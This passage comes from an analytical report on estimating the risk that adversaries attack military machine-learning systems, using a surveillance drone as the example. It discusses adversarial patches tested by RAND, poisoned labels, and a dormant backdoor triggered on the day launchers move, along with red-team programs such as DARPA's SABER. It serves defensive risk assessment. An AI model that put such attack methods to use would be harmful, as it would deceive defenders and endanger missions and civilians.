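This rate is crude because 148 of the 495 flaws had been public for more than a year before anyone saw an attack, so they aren't among the newly published flaws in the denominator. Another way to estimate the rate is to follow the flaws published in one year. CyberScoop's *Vulnerabilities grew like weeds in 2025, but only 1% were weaponized* gives VulnCheck's figures for 2025, when attackers exploited 422 of the more than 40,000 flaws published that year. That share will probably rise, because many flaws are first attacked long after they are published.

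The count also varies by source. Google found only 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026 (Greig, 2026, *Google*). Per month, that is about a fifth of VulnCheck's figure. Even VulnCheck can only count attacks that someone notices. It runs deliberately vulnerable computers to attract attackers. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) describes attacks those computers recorded on eight flaws in a medical records program, none of which was on the US government's list.

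Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, does not divide exploited flaws by published ones, because more organizations can now issue identifiers and the number of published flaws can grow without any change in what attackers do. VulnCheck's ratio fell from 2.7 percent in late 2023 to 1.4 percent, even though the number of exploited flaws rose.

A drone contractor could still start with an estimate of 1 or 2 percent for a newly published flaw in its training software, and adjust it for what it knows about the flaw. But that rate covers exploitation by anyone, anywhere. The chance that a particular intelligence service uses the flaw against this contractor could be much higher or lower.

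### Does military AI really have no base rate?

A base rate needs a defined class of past cases, a count of the attacks among them, and some reason to expect future cases to be similar. The argument that military AI has no usable base rate rests on five premises: few cases are known, governments keep cases secret, many attacks go unnoticed, the systems keep changing, and peacetime data are weak evidence about war.

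DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, says on the page for *SABER*, its program to build an AI red team, that nobody has practically demonstrated the "theoretical" attacks on AI systems in operational settings. The best-known candidate for a real case is a Russian Tu-95 bomber that a satellite photographed in August 2023 with car tires on its wings and fuselage. US Central Command's chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, later confirmed that the tires were meant to confuse image-matching missiles, according to The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers*.

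Business Insider reported Moore's remarks more cautiously, as saying that tires *can* confuse such weapons, and noted a rival theory that the tires were shields. Russia has never explained them, according to SlashGear's *Why Do Some Russian Fighter Jets Have Tires On Wings?*. An earlier article, The War Zone's *Russia Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Aerial Attack*, called the tires a cheap improvisation of unknown effectiveness. The weapons may not use machine learning, since missiles were matching images long before modern AI. The tires are decent evidence that a military will try cheap evasion, but they provide no success rate. Whether there are "few cases" also depends on which class is counted, since there are few known attacks on military machine learning but many cases of camouflage against sensors.

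Secrecy means there is no public base rate, but a program with access to classified reports may have more information. Secrecy also biases the public record toward attacks that are visible from outside. Commercial satellite images revealed the tires placed on Russian bombers, but they could not reveal a poisoning attack that altered a label file. Counting public cases would therefore make evasion look more common relative to poisoning than it is.

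Undetected attacks are a bigger problem. Zhang and colleagues note that the defender is at a disadvantage against attacks that hide objects, because a successful attack leaves nothing to notice. An empty record is therefore useful only if the program has tested its monitors. It can do this by planting attacks of its own and measuring how many the monitors catch. Suppose the drone makes 200 flights under similar conditions and nobody detects an attack. If the monitors catch every attack, the program can be 95 percent confident that the enemy attacks fewer than about 1.5 percent of flights. If they catch one attack in ten, that limit rises to about 15 percent.

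These systems change quickly. Zhang and colleagues simulated metal reflectors on vehicles in radar images, which cut a detector's score on a standard accuracy measure from 57 to 32 percent. After they retrained the detector on such images, it scored 56 percent. A success rate measured before the retraining would not have applied afterwards. Individual software flaws also appear and disappear, but VulnCheck's rate remains useful because it describes a whole class of flaws. Change therefore undermines old success rates more than old attempt rates.

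The difference between peace and war matters most for evasion. Zhang and colleagues argue that an attack can be used only once if the defender discovers it, so an enemy with a good roof pattern has a reason to save it for a war. The enemy can't save poisoning for a war, because it has to alter the labels before the contractor trains the model that will fly in that war. Spies and hackers also work in peacetime, so a record of attempted break-ins at the labeling subcontractor would be useful evidence.

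The argument is strong for the attempt term and weaker for the access term. It hardly applies to the effect term, which a red team can measure on the current model.

### RAND's Jeep

Zhang and colleagues tried to measure the effect of one kind of attack outdoors. They imagined US forces using cameras, radar and intercepted signals to search for a valuable asset that an enemy was trying to hide. For the camera test, a Jeep carrying printed patterns drove around a remote site while a drone filmed it from up to 400 feet. The researchers designed the patterns with complete knowledge of the three vision models they were attacking.

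When the researchers added the patterns to images digitally, detection rates fell to nearly zero. The printed versions sometimes kept the models from locating the Jeep correctly at low altitude, but they stopped working above about 100 feet, where the camera could no longer make out the pattern. The researchers think an enemy would need patterns at least the size of football fields at realistic distances.

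This is good evidence that the roof pattern's success probability is well below the one-half in the opening example. The 100-foot limit doesn't apply directly to other drones, though, because the number of pixels the pattern fills matters more than altitude. A drone with a longer lens might be fooled from much higher up.

Another of their calculations is too optimistic for the defender. They say that even if a pattern fooled the model in 99 percent of video frames, the model would still identify the vehicle once every 100 frames, or every 3.3 seconds at 30 frames per second. This assumes that errors in different frames are independent. Consecutive frames show nearly the same scene from the same angle, so a pattern that works in one frame will probably work in the next. The vehicle might therefore stay hidden for a whole pass and then be easy to identify on the next one.

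The study also tested how much an attacker gains from stealing the model. On a simple dataset of small images, the model's accuracy fell from 73 percent to 8 percent when the attacker had a perfect copy, and to 18 percent when the attacker had neither the training data nor the right design and had to build a substitute. Zhang and colleagues warn that results will vary, but if a real vehicle detector behaved like this, keeping the model secret would reduce the likelihood of evasion only slightly.

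"Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence" concludes that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the Department of Defense than academic research implies. That conclusion doesn't extend to poisoning or decoys, which the report didn't test, or to an enemy who can alter images inside the network. The report is also four years old, and both detectors and attacks have changed since.

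### Borrowing a record from something similar

When no record of an attack exists, analysts can use records of related attacks. VulnCheck found 28 exploited flaws in AI products in the first half of 2026, including tools for building and running models. On one product, Langflow, attackers stole credentials, installed cryptocurrency miners and tried to spread to other computers. A contractor that uses such tools should probably raise its estimate of the access term. These attacks provide very little evidence about the likelihood of poisoning, because an attacker who steals passwords for profit has a different goal from one who poisons a model to hide missile launchers.

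Zhang and colleagues suggest electronic warfare in World War II as a reference point for military AI. The Allied and Axis powers kept inventing ways to defeat each other's radio and radar, so an attempt against any important system was close to certain. Starting from wartime radar therefore gives an estimate of nearly 100 percent, compared with 1 or 2 percent from the software rate. Neither class is obviously wrong. The software rate covers individual flaws, most of which no attacker needs, while the radar history covers whole systems in a long war. Analysts should report the results from several classes and give a wide range if those results are far apart.

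### Scoring the experts

Programs can also ask experts, but some experts are much better at estimating than others. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method for identifying the better ones. Each expert first answers test questions whose answers the organizer already knows. For each question, the expert gives low, middle, and high values that they think the true answer has a 5, 50, and 95 percent chance of falling below.

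With 20 test questions, a well-calibrated expert should have about one true answer below the low value, nine between low and middle, nine between middle and high, and one above the high value. The calibration score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by chance, deviate from this pattern at least as much as the tested expert did. An expert with two true answers below the low value, two above the high value, and the other 16 split evenly around the middle value scores about 0.62. With five below and five above, the score falls to about 0.0001.

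Cooke multiplies this by a score for how narrow the ranges are, so an expert can't score well by answering "between 0 and 100 percent" every time. The product sets each expert's weight on the real questions, and experts with very poor calibration can get none. A program could use the method to check the people who make estimates like the 7 percent in Bryant's attack tree.

Experts' scores on test questions are much better evidence for their estimates of access and effect than for their estimates of whether an enemy will attempt an attack. For access, the organizer could ask how often past red teams got into contractors' networks. For effect, the organizer could ask about the results of past camouflage experiments. But nobody has a set of known answers about enemies trying to poison military models. The organizer could ask how long past enemies took to field a jammer against a new radar, but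 an expert who answers that well may still be badly wrong about whether an enemy would try bribery.

### Cost as a stand-in for intent

Estimating the resources an attack requires is usually easier than judging whether an enemy wants to carry it out. Zhang and colleagues recommend asking about both, as well as what the enemy could plausibly do and what resources the defender would need for a fix.

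Another experiment compared an expensive, mathematically optimized attack, which adds noise too faint for people to notice, with simpler ways of degrading a recording. The target was a speaker-identification model that recognized voices correctly 82 percent of the time. The optimized attack reduced its accuracy to 70 percent, ordinary static to 56 percent, and a lower sampling rate to 32 percent. The comparison is a little unfair because the optimized attack was built to fool transcription models, not speaker identification. Even so, that attack needed complete knowledge of its target and didn't work reliably over the air, so a sensible enemy would start with the simpler methods.

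Attackers tend to prefer simple methods, including break-ins. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) concludes that cyber attacks on the AI parts of a system are often more practical than mathematical attacks, provided that the attacker has access. Russia's use of tires and the phishing pages with cropped and blurred images also fit this pattern.

A low price doesn't by itself make an attack likely. The radar reflectors in the RAND study are cheap and portable, but they show up as bright spots that could lead the defender to take a closer look. An enemy that badly needs to move launchers unseen may also be willing to pay a bribe. Cost is most useful for comparing two attacks that achieve the same thing. If mud hides a truck as well as a printed pattern does, the enemy will probably use mud. Analysts can't tell from cost whether that enemy is 5 or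 50 percent likely to attack at all.

### Measuring success rates, and where SABER stands

Published attack success rates are a poor substitute for tests on the real system. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) explains that most attack demonstrations took place in labs where researchers controlled the data and could see inside the model. Zhang and colleagues reproduced many academic attacks but could not reproduce others, and suspected that some published results were cherry-picked.

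DARPA is trying to do better with SABER, a 24-month program that will attack autonomous ground and air systems in battlefield settings, using physical, electronic and cyber methods as well as adversarial AI. SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* describes four stages: four months of planning, nine months of exercises with ground vehicles, a repeat of those exercises with drones, and a final stage to write up the lessons. In February 2026, DARPA announced a $3.9 million SABER contract with BAE Systems, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026), and more may follow. If the 24 months began with that contract, the drone exercises would start around March 2027.

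SABER may also produce fewer success rates than analysts would like. A potential bidder asked how DARPA would weigh new and varied attack effects against repeatable ones, and DARPA (2025) answered that novelty was "a heavy focus" and that repeatability would matter too. A single success with a new attack is valuable because it proves the attack is possible, but estimating a success rate takes repeated trials. If a roof pattern works on 6 of 10 independent flights, the 95 percent confidence interval for its success rate is about 26 to 88 percent. With 60 successes in 100 flights, the interval is about 50 to 70 percent. Few programs can afford 100 flights for one pattern, so even measured rates will often have wide confidence intervals.

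### Ranking attacks with ranges

Wide likelihood ranges can still be enough to rank some attacks. Suppose a program compares three attacks on the drone, using numbers invented for this example. Likelihood here means the chance that an adversary attempts the attack, gains the necessary access and achieves the intended effect.

| Attack | Likelihood | Mission capability lost | Expected mission loss |
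|---|---|---|---|
| A: poisoned labels that hide trucks and launchers | 0.01 to 0.3 | 80 percent | 0.8 to 24 percent |
| B: a printed roof pattern | 0.05 to 0.15 | 10 percent | 0.5 to 1.5 percent |
| C: mud on the roof | 0.2 to 0.6 | 10 percent | 2 to 6 percent |

The program doesn't need better estimates to rank mud (C) above the printed pattern (B), because even the lowest value for C is higher than the highest value for B. It can't rank A, because A could be less serious than B or four times as serious as the worst case for C.

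Replacing A's range with one number hides this problem. The midpoint, 0.155, gives an expected loss of 12.4 percent and puts A clearly first. An analyst who thinks in multiples might instead take the geometric mean, about 0.055, which gives 4.4 percent and puts A almost level with C's midpoint of 4 percent. How urgent A looks would depend largely on which average the analyst chose, and most readers would not know there had been a choice.

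The program therefore most needs evidence about A's likelihood, though not an exact figure. If A's likelihood is above 0.075, A outranks C whatever C's true value is, and if it is below 0.025, C outranks A. Splitting that likelihood into its parts shows which part to investigate. Suppose A's ranges are 0.2 to 0.5 for the attempt, 0.5 to 0.6 for access and 0.1 to 1 for the effect. The effect has by far the widest range, and a label-flipping experiment can narrow it.

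If the result is between 0.8 and 0.9, A's likelihood is between 0.08 and 0.27, and A moves to the top of the ranking without any new information about the enemy. If the effect is between 0.1 and 0.2, A's expected loss is between 0.8 and 4.8 percent, which still overlaps with C's. The program would then have to request intelligence on the attempt or accept that it can't rank A and C.

Attacks can sometimes be ranked even when their likelihood ranges overlap. A war would make the enemy more likely to try both the mud and the printed pattern, so analysts should compare them under the same assumption about war. They should also give reasons for each range. Giving every attack a likelihood of 0 to 1 is honest but makes ranking impossible, and narrow ranges invented without reasons are as arbitrary as single made-up numbers.

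### Should analysts give a number at all?

There is a reasonable case for refusing to assign a numerical probability. A figure such as 0.07 looks like a measurement, and people who later see it in a spreadsheet or briefing may not realize it was a guess. It can also give a program an excuse to skip a test. Nathaniel Bastian, who manages SABER, told SIGNAL Media that there isn't yet a way to really quantify the real-world risks to these systems, so a contractor's working group should be cautious about offering precise probabilities.

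The group still has to choose which attacks to test. If it spends ten days on roof patterns and none on labels, it has judged how likely each attack is, and refusing to write that judgment down makes it harder to challenge. Leaving intent out of the calculation doesn't remove the judgment either.

The case for numbers is stronger, provided they are ranges and someone records the reason for each end. Refusing to estimate access and effect is hard to defend, because tests can check those estimates. Analysts can often avoid giving a probability for the attempt by working out the threshold that would change the decision, such as the ratio of 2.4 in the opening example. An intelligence officer who rightly refuses to put a percentage on either attack may still be able to say whether the enemy is that much more likely to try paint than poisoning.

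## Measuring the mission consequence of degraded model performance

Consequence can be nearly as hard to estimate as likelihood when the target is a machine-learning model. If malware shuts down the drone's ground station, surveillance stops and the damage is obvious. After a successful attack on the vision model, the drone still flies and the model still draws boxes around most vehicles, but it makes more mistakes, and someone has to estimate how much they affect the mission.

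### From model metric to mission outcome

The damage passes through three levels. A model metric, such as the share of missile launchers the model misses, describes the model's output on individual images. A system function is a job the drone and the analysts do together, such as finding a launcher and reporting it before it leaves the road. The mission outcome is what the commander wants from the flights, perhaps that no launcher reaches the coast unseen.

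A loss at one level can shrink or grow at the next. If the drone passes each launcher several times, the model may detect on a later pass what it missed on the first. But if the analysts are already busy, a few more false alarms can make them overlook real targets. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, warns that technical measures of performance may not correlate directly with performance in operations.

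Academic evaluations typically examine a model in isolation, according to Smith, Martinez and colleagues (2023) at Sandia National Laboratories. Their paper, *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components*, recommends that red teams record what an attack does to the model, follow the effects downstream, and then quantify how much the whole system degrades.

Model metrics are often a poor starting point for that work. HEART's *Evaluation Metrics*, part of the documentation for a software library that tests models against attacks, describes mean average precision as the main metric for object detectors. This metric combines a detector's performance across many alert settings, but the drone uses only one, so an analyst can't convert the score into missed launchers per day. To make that conversion possible, the red team has to report the miss rate and false-alarm rate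 at the setting the drone uses.

### Three looks at the same launcher

Suppose the model normally misses a launcher on 10 percent of looks, and an attack raises this to 20 percent. The drone gets three looks at each launcher, and one detection is enough. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing a launcher all three times rises from 0.001 (0.1³) to 0.008 (0.2³).

Independence between looks is a bad assumption for many attacks. Paint on a roof will still be there on the second pass, and a model that has learned from poisoned labels to ignore one type of launcher will probably ignore it every time. If the three looks always fail together, the chance of missing the launcher on all of them is 0.2.

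| Situation | Missed per look | Missed on all three looks | Launchers missed per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, independent misses | 0.1 | 0.001 | 1 |
| Attack, independent misses | 0.2 | 0.008 | 8 |
| Attack that always hides one launcher in nine | 0.2 | 0.112 | 112 |
| Attack, all three looks fail together | 0.2 | 0.2 | 200 |

The third row is probably the most realistic for paint. The enemy has a pattern that always works but uses it on only one launcher in nine, and the model misses the others at the normal rate. The average miss rate per look is 1/9 + (8/9 × 0.1), which is again 0.2.

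A tester who reports only the share of images in which the model missed a launcher would score all three attacks the same. But if the mission's value is proportional to the number of launchers found, the expected loss ranges from 0.7 percent to 20 percent, a 28-fold difference before accounting for the likelihood of each attack.

The first row may be too optimistic as well. A launcher under trees is hard to see on every pass, so ordinary misses also tend to repeat. If they always repeated, the drone would miss 100 launchers in 1,000 without any attack, and the attack would only double that number.

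Testers can measure the correlation by flying past the same vehicles twice and recording results by vehicle instead of by image. Of the launchers the model missed on the first pass, it should miss 20 percent on the second if the misses are independent. It would miss 60 percent in the third row's case and all of them in the fourth's. The test should also vary the angle and sensor between passes, since another angle or radar may detect a vehicle that an identical pass would miss.

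### Thirty false alarms a day

An attack can also make the model report targets that aren't there. Suppose the drone observes 1,000 objects a day, of which 10 are real targets. The model detects 90 percent of the targets and raises a false alarm on 1 percent of the other 990 objects. An attack, perhaps using decoys, increases the false alarm rate to 3 percent.

| | Before the attack | After the attack |
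|---|---|---|
| True alerts per day | 9 | 9 |
| False alarms per day | 9.9 | 29.7 |
| Share of alerts that are true | 48 percent | 23 percent |
| Accuracy over all objects | 98.9 percent | 96.9 percent |

Accuracy falls by only two percentage points and recall doesn't change, but the share of alerts that are true falls by half. Accuracy is especially misleading here because a model that never raised an alert would score 99 percent, higher than the working model scored before the attack.

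The damage also depends on how common targets are. If 100 of the 1,000 objects were real targets, the same attack would reduce the share of true alerts only from 91 to 77 percent. A consequence score from an exercise with many enemy vehicles may therefore be too low for a road with few.

A program can cause this problem without an enemy attack. In its 2025 guidebook on developmental testing, the Department of Defense gives the hypothetical example of a chemical-agent detector whose developers are rewarded only for catching attacks. Training then penalizes misses so heavily that false alarms may make the detector unusable. The guidebook also cautions against standard scores such as F1, which weights recall and precision (the share of alerts that are true) equally, although few commanders would.

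### When analysts run out of time

Extra false alarms may do little harm until the analysts can't keep up. If each alert takes 20 minutes to check and the analysts have ten hours a day for checking, they can check 30 alerts a day. At a false-alarm rate of 1 percent they get about 19 alerts a day, and at 2 percent about 29. The higher rate leaves them less free time, but they still check every alert.

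At a false-alarm rate of 3 percent, the analysts get about 39 alerts and leave nine unchecked. If those nine are a random sample, the analysts find about seven of the ten real targets instead of nine. Raising the rate from 1 to 2 percent therefore loses no targets, but raising it from 2 to 3 percent loses about two a day.

This makes it risky to score attacks one at a time. Two attacks that each add one percentage point would both get a consequence of zero, although together they would hide two targets a day. A red team should therefore find the point at which the system can no longer compensate, then identify which attacks, alone or combined, could push it that far. The Department of Defense's *DoDM 5000.99* (2024), a manual on survivability and lethality testing, similarly requires testers to identify the conditions under which a system can still operate with a stated likelihood of success.

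Loss of trust can create another threshold. If three out of four alerts are false, analysts may start dismissing them unread, or the commander may switch the model off. The loss then depends on how well the analysts manage without it. If they would find six targets a day by watching the video themselves, switching the model off loses three targets a day. This loss could outlast the attack, because analysts may keep ignoring the model after the contractor repairs it.

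The Department of Defense guidebook describes trust as properly calibrated when people's reliance on a system matches its performance, so analysts should rely less on a poisoned model. It is harder for them to adjust when the attack causes misses, because they can check a false alarm but get no alert when the model misses a launcher. The guidebook also warns that people often become less engaged as AI takes over their tasks. Analysts may therefore be less likely to notice a missed launcher the more comfortable they are with the model.

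### Errors that the average hides

The enemy can degrade the model's ability to find one type of vehicle without affecting the rest. Suppose the contractor tests the model on 1,000 vehicles, including 20 launchers, and it normally finds 900, including 18 launchers. After a targeted attack, it still finds the other 882 vehicles but none of the launchers. Recall over all vehicles falls from 90 percent to 88.2 percent, so the model still passes if the contract requires 85 percent.

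The National Academies note that the Air Force's existing tests can reveal an attack that pushes performance below the required range. These tests are more useful if a program sets a separate requirement for each type of vehicle that matters. The drone's test would then reveal an attack that made the model miss all 20 launchers, but it would be less reliable for smaller changes. A healthy model that finds 90 percent of launchers has about a 13 percent chance of finding 16 or fewer out of 20, so a result of 16 is weak evidence of an attack. To detect smaller changes reliably, the contractor would need more launcher images, which are probably scarce.

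Averages over time can be just as misleading. An enemy with a working backdoor could leave it unused for 99 days, then put the trigger symbol on every launcher on the day they all move. If detection falls from 90 percent to zero that day, the 100-day average is still 89.1 percent, even though the mission may have existed mainly to detect the launchers on that day.

Accidental failures don't usually happen at the worst moment, but an enemy who can switch on an attack at will can choose that moment. For such attacks, analysts should estimate the loss on the most important plausible day and report it beside the average. Using only the worst day would exaggerate the consequence of attacks whose timing the enemy can't control, such as label flipping that degrades the model from the moment it is deployed.

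### Harm to civilians

A score based on launchers found does not count a bus that the model mistakes for a launcher. The surveillance drone carries no weapons, but another unit may act on what its analysts report. Suppose analysts wrongly confirm one false alarm in 1,000. Over 100 days, the rise from about 10 to about 30 false alarms a day would increase wrong confirmations from about one to about three. The increase could be larger, since tired analysts with a long queue may wrongly confirm a larger share of false alarms.

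An attack like this might barely change the mission score, and a strike on a bus might count only as a wasted missile. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), by Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, several of them from the Pentagon's AI office, defines harm more broadly, including undesirable effects on individuals, property, the environment and society as well as on mission outcomes. The 2024 survivability and lethality manual also includes collateral damage in the evaluation, where applicable.

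The simplest solution is to report civilian harm separately. Adding it to the mission score would require deciding how many missed launchers are equivalent to one civilian death, and a red team should not make that decision. Separate reporting complicates the ranking, because one attack can be worse for the mission and another worse for civilians. A senior official then has to decide how many test days each attack deserves.

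### Expert ratings

The easiest way to estimate consequence is to have experts rate each attack on a written scale, such as one running from 1 for a minor delay to 5 for mission failure. Bryant objects in his 2024 briefing that the usual risk matrix is several steps removed from risk to the mission. The drone example supports his objection. A ten-point fall in recall sounds minor, so a rater might reasonably give it a 2, but it could mean either 7 or 199 more missed launchers per 1,000.

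Experts are probably more reliable on smaller questions about their own work. An experienced analyst can say how long an alert takes to check, and a commander can say how many false alarms would make them switch the model off. Someone else can then calculate the mission consequence from these answers. A cyber table top gives the experts more structure. The Department of War's *DoW Cyber Table Top Guide* (2026) describes an exercise in which one team carries out a realistic mission while an opposing team attacks it.

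### Simulation

A simulation can estimate how an attack on a model affects the mission outcome. *Evaluating the Impact of Cyber Attacks on Missions*, a paper from MITRE, proposes models that connect a computer system's capabilities to measures such as the number of targets destroyed. For the drone, analysts could simulate thousands of days with the error rates from before an attack, repeat the simulation with the error rates from after it, and count the launchers that get through in each case.

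The simulation's results depend on assumptions that are easy to overlook. If the programmer treats each look at a launcher as an independent chance to detect it, the simulated drone will miss 8 launchers in 1,000, even if a painted roof would hide the same launcher on every look. Simulated analysts get tired or stop trusting the model only if someone has written a rule for it.

The Department of Defense guidebook also warns that a vision model may react to details that people ignore, so a simulated road that looks right to a person can still produce different errors than a real road would. The most faithful simulations run the drone's actual software in real time, so the government must have bought the rights to that software. Testers can use a detailed simulation to check a simpler one, then run the simpler one many more times.

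Few published studies of attacked models report results in mission terms. Bryant's simulation of armed drones counted targets struck, but it modeled a cyber attack on the drones rather than a rise in a vision model's error rates, so its results can't be used to score the consequence of poisoned labels.

### Live tests with operators

Live tests are the best way to learn how people react. Under the 2024 survivability and lethality manual, testers use known and newly discovered weaknesses to try to degrade critical functions while users carry out missions. They also observe how users and cyber defenders respond and recover. For AI-enabled systems, the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) requires testers to evaluate the consequences of potential errors and whether users can recognize unexpected behavior and react in time. It makes mapping the model's capabilities to operational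 requirements optional (tests "may include" it), although it is hard to see how anyone could evaluate the consequences without that mapping.

The measured consequence can depend on who operates the system. The contractor's best analysts might cope easily with 39 alerts a day when an ordinary unit could not. The Department of Defense guidebook recommends assessing training on representative users rather than engineers, contractors or "golden" crews, and measuring workload in both normal and abnormal conditions.

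Live tests are too small to measure rare failures. In a test with 100 launchers, the expected number missed on all three looks is 0.1 without an attack, 0.8 with an attack that causes independent misses, and 20 with an attack that makes the three looks fail together. The test would easily reveal the last case but could not reliably tell the first two apart.

A program can fly fewer test flights by measuring each step separately. The red team first attacks the model and measures the new error rates, including how often misses repeat. Analysts then work through recorded flights with 10, 20 or 30 false alarms a day, and testers count the real targets they report. This second test needs no aircraft and no working attack, so it might not use any of the 40 red-team days. Its main weaknesses are that analysts who know they are being tested may stay more alert than usual, and that a few days of recordings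 can't show how their trust would change over months of false alarms.

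## Attackers who respond to the defense

Acting on a ranking of attacks can make it out of date. Suppose the working group for the surveillance drone ranks poisoned labels first, so the contractor has a second person check every label. The enemy now has less reason to bribe a labeler and may disguise trucks with paint and netting instead. The group's estimate of how likely the enemy is to paint a truck may have been reasonable before the fix, but it is too low afterwards.

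An adaptive adversary is an attacker who changes methods in response to the defense. The argument against fixed likelihood scores goes like this:

1. Attackers choose between attacks.
2. They observe the defense, or guess what it is.
3. The likelihood of each attack therefore depends on what the defender has fixed.
4. A likelihood score from before a fix is therefore unreliable after it.

Safety engineers could mostly ignore this problem, because an earthquake doesn't move to another town after the first one reinforces its buildings.

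### What a fix is worth if the enemy switches

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a successful attack A would cause a mission loss of 10 units and a successful attack B a loss of 8. The enemy will try one of them, and it will succeed unless the program has fixed the weakness it exploits. Likelihood here means only the chance that the enemy tries an attack, which analysts put at 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. If neither weakness is fixed, the expected loss is (0.8 × 10) + (0.2 × 8), or 9.6.

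Fixing A should cut the expected loss from 9.6 to 1.6. But an enemy who notices the fix will try B instead and do 8 units of damage, so the fix removes a sixth of the expected loss instead of the five sixths that the analysts predicted.

The program could instead divide its effort, giving a share x to A and the rest to B. The damage would then be 10 × (1 − x) from A and 8x from B. An enemy who always picks the more damaging attack does the least harm when these are equal, which happens when x is 10/18, or about 56 percent. The damage from either attack is then about 4.4.

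| Plan | Loss if the enemy keeps its old habits | Loss if the enemy picks the worse attack |
|---|---|---|
| No fix | 9.6 | 10 |
| All effort on A | 1.6 | 8 |
| All effort on B | 8 | 10 |
| 56 percent on A, 44 percent on B | 4.4 | 4.4 |

The last row assumes that damage falls in proportion to effort, which is true of only some fixes. Checking a random half of the labels should catch about half of the false ones, but encrypting half of a radio link achieves nothing. If half a fix did nothing against either attack, the program would do better to fix A completely and accept a loss of 8. If the first half of the effort removed three quarters of the damage, and the rest followed the same curve, splitting the effort about 53 to 47 between A and B would limit the loss to 2.2.

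### The argument over terrorism risk

Terrorism analysts have argued about this problem for years. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) set priorities with the formula risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence. Threat is the chance of an attempt and vulnerability is the chance that the attempt succeeds, so the drone program would be multiplying the same quantities.

Cox, who also criticized risk matrices, objected to this formula in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"* (2008). He argued that it ignores correlations between the three numbers, and that the numbers are subjective and ambiguous. He preferred two-level models, in which the defender predicts the attacker's best response to each possible defense and then chooses the defense with the best result. The 56–44 split comes from a very small model of this kind.

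The dispute became more heated over bioterrorism. In 2006, DHS completed an assessment that ranked 28 biological agents by risk. Experts had supplied probabilities for each of the terrorists' decisions, such as which pathogen to use and which target to attack. DHS asked the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, to review the work. The council's report, *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), found problems ranging from mathematical mistakes to the way DHS had modeled terrorist behavior.

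*Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008), by five members of the review committee, summarized the objection that DHS had treated terrorists' decisions like earthquakes or reactor failures. It proposed three kinds of model that calculate the attacker's choices instead of relying on experts to supply them. In one, the defender invests in defenses that the attacker can see, the attacker responds, and the defender then reacts with what those investments bought.

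Their argument about September 11, 2001 is weaker. They say that experts using the DHS method before the attacks would have multiplied several small probabilities and dismissed the plot as insignificant. This calculation does make any single detailed scenario look negligible. But an event tree, the branching diagram DHS used, contains many scenarios, and their total risk needn't be small.

DHS promised to adopt all "credible, substantiated and actionable" recommendations, according to its page on the review. Ezell, Bennett and colleagues defended the original approach in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010). They accepted that terrorists adapt, but argued that experts can estimate probabilities for the current defenses and reassess them after each new defense. They suggested showing decision-makers the new figures beside the old ones, because it is nearly impossible to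 know whether terrorists have noticed a change.

They also pointed out that avoiding numbers has its own dangers. In 1951, US intelligence analysts called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". One of them, Sherman Kent, meant a 65 percent chance, while his co-authors meant anything from 20 to 80 percent.

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, replied with small counterexamples. In one, experts rank five attacks by likelihood and the attacker learns the ranking. The attacker avoids the top two because the defender may be ready for them, and the bottom two because they probably won't work, so he picks the third. The two attacks ranked most likely therefore have no chance of happening. If the attacker instead chooses whichever attack the experts rank first, any ranking will come true, even a random one.

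Keeping the ranking secret doesn't solve the problem. In another of their examples, a terrorist group can attack one of two ports, here called North and South. An attack has a 30 percent chance of success at North and a 60 percent chance at South. A successful attack kills a million people at an undefended port, 100,000 at a heavily defended one, and 200,000 if the defender protects both ports lightly. South looks like the more likely target, so the defender is tempted to put all the defenses there.

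But suppose the group can find out in advance whether the attack on South would work. Four times in ten it learns that the attack would fail, and it goes to North instead. The expected number of deaths is then 180,000 if the defender protects only South and 144,000 if the defender protects both ports. The defender's probabilities were correct, but the attacker acted on better information. An enemy with a stolen copy of the drone's vision model could do the same by testing roof patterns on it before deciding whether to use one.

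Historical data can be just as misleading. Brown and Cox invented this record of two kinds of attack, here called X and Y:

| | Attack X succeeded | Attack Y succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50 percent) | 10 of 11 (91 percent) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5 percent) | 100 of 1,000 (10 percent) |
| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 (46 percent) | 110 of 1,011 (11 percent) |

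Both groups succeed about twice as often with Y as with X, but a defender who sees only the totals will defend against X. If that defense pushes attackers to Y, it could roughly double each group's success rate. This conclusion depends on the elite attackers who switch doing as well as the few who had already chosen Y, whose 11 attempts might have been unusually good opportunities.

An opponent objected that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, answered that analysts can't take account of knowledge that only the attacker has. They are right, but their remedy, modeling the attacker's best response, has a similar weakness because it requires knowing the attacker's goals, budget and information. To deal with this, they consider every set of attack probabilities that fits what the defender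 knows and choose the defense with the smallest worst-case loss.

The two sides differ less in practice than they seem to. Reassessing after each fix keeps a ranking current, but it comes too late to help choose the fix. In the example with costs of 10 and 8, the program would learn that the enemy had switched to B only after spending everything on A. To avoid this, it could estimate how each possible fix would change the likelihoods before choosing one, which is already a simple model of how the attacker responds.

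### Security games

A security game is a mathematical model of a defender who has to protect several targets with too few guards. In the usual version, a Stackelberg game, the defender moves first by choosing how often to guard each target. The attacker learns these frequencies, but not where the guards will be on a given day, and attacks whichever target offers the best result. Perrault, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *AI for Social Impact*, give the defender's expected result for an attack on target i as

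cᵢ × (result if guarded) + (1 − cᵢ) × (result if unguarded)

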